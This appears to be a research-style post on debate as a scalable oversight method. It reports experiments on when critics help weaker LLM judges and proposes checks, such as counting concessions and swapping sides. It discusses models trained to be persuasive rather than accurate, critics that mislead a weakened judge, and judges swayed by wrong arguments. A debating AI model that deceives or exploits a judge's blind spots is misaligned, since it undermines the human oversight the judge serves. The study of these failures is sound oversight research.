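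In a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger asked whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible does best by arguing for the side it believes. Self-play with stories gives some reason to think judges can benefit when debaters train to win, but those debaters started from honesty-trained models. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. The critics that learned to make spurious objections, and the one told to mislead a weakened judge, show that this can happen even in mathematics.

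The evidence so far supports a limited version of the first view. When debaters can quote from a text and the judge can trust the quotations, the side arguing for the truth has an advantage, even against human opponents who are determined to lie. There is much less reason to rely on that advantage when the judge cannot check the evidence or when a model has learned to deceive.

### How much opposition a judge needs

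If one side might give up, an organiser may want to require several rounds of attack and reply. Elasky and colleagues found that a single objection can be enough, but their critics were free to agree with the solution they were judging.

The model that wrote the solution and a copy of it acting as critic each gave two speeches to a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the judge heard no critic. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every solution.

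They also examined transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and recorded how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
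| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Because both things changed together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The gain in the first pairing also depended on the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

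Where the critic helped, it was mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in these three pairings. The judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so it had largely adopted the position of a more accurate model.

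A reader commenting on the post *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the procedure sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" (a judge with extra help) than adversarial debate. The respondent agreed that it was not adversarial, which limits what the result implies for assigned sides. When a critic is free to agree, its choice to disagree gives the judge information, but an opponent with an assigned side disagrees whatever it believes, so the judge can learn only from its arguments and the replies to them.

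The replies matter most when an advocate is willing to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakened judge became more reliable when the solver could answer a bluffing critic. In the human debates, judges stopped after one round in 25% of the cases they got wrong, before anyone could refute the opening speeches. Judges who had heard a refutation did not necessarily need more rounds. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that weak judges became less accurate as debates went on.

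An organiser who wants a second opinion on a solution can therefore ask an untrained critic once, without assigning it a side. But if the organiser suspects that an advocate may lie, they need an opponent who will object to the lie and can do so before the verdict. Further rounds add little if the opponent has already conceded.

### Checks to run before trusting a verdict

The first check is to count concessions. Someone who does not know the right answers should read the debates, or check a model's labels against a sample, and record which side conceded and in which round. The count should include self-defeating arguments, since they can reveal the answer as clearly as a concession does.

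If the answers are known, the organiser can separate concessions by the wrong side from concessions by the right side. Suppose the right side concedes in a share *d* of debates and the judge is then always wrong. The accuracy in contested debates is

a = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c − d).

In the hypothetical case, if the right side also conceded in 5% of debates, *a* would be 71% instead of 66%. Measuring this accuracy directly from the contested debates is better, because judges do not always follow a concession. A report should give both that figure and the overall accuracy, with the number of debates used to calculate each.

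Without an answer key, an organiser can still count the conceded debates and treat each as a single model's opinion. If one debate settles a real decision and a debater concedes, no opponent has tested the answer, however confident the judge is.

The next check is to rerun the debate with the sides swapped, in case one model is better at arguing. Even if the same answer wins both times, both models may have disbelieved the losing answer and argued weakly for it, which swapping cannot detect.

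To test whether the losing side argued weakly, the organiser can strengthen it. A person could take over that side, or a model that gives that side's answer when it isn't assigned one. The organiser could also generate more drafts for that side and choose the most persuasive. If the verdict changes, the original case was probably weaker than it needed to be, but the new verdict may still be wrong because the stronger advocate may have misled the judge. If the verdict stays the same, the organiser has more reason to trust it, though an even stronger case might exist.

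A judge's confidence can't replace these checks. Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident in a verdict but reversed it when the answers swapped positions. Human confidence is more informative, but how well it predicts accuracy varies between experiments. When people judging the story debates were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. At the same threshold, judges in Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology were right 74% of the time. An organiser who wants to rely on confidence should first test the judge on similar questions with known answers.

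The organiser can use the same test questions to check whether the debaters know more than the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. To compare knowledge in a debate with assigned sides, the organiser can ask the debaters' model each question without giving it a side, then compare its answers with the judge's. If the model is no more accurate than the judge, its concessions are poor evidence of which answer is correct.

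Finally, the organiser should compare the verdicts with the answers the judge gives alone, and do this separately for the contested debates, which are the ones that tested an answer. If the judge is right in 66% of these after reading the arguments and would have been right in 66% without them, the arguments did not improve the judge's accuracy on average.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while judges who start out wrong get worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about each topic and others to hold a false one. Reading debates changed their overall accuracy only from 52.3% to 50.8%. Copies with true beliefs improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, but copies with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, debate raised the accuracy of copies with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%. An organiser who hopes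 debate will correct a mistaken judge should therefore look first at the questions the judge got wrong without debate.
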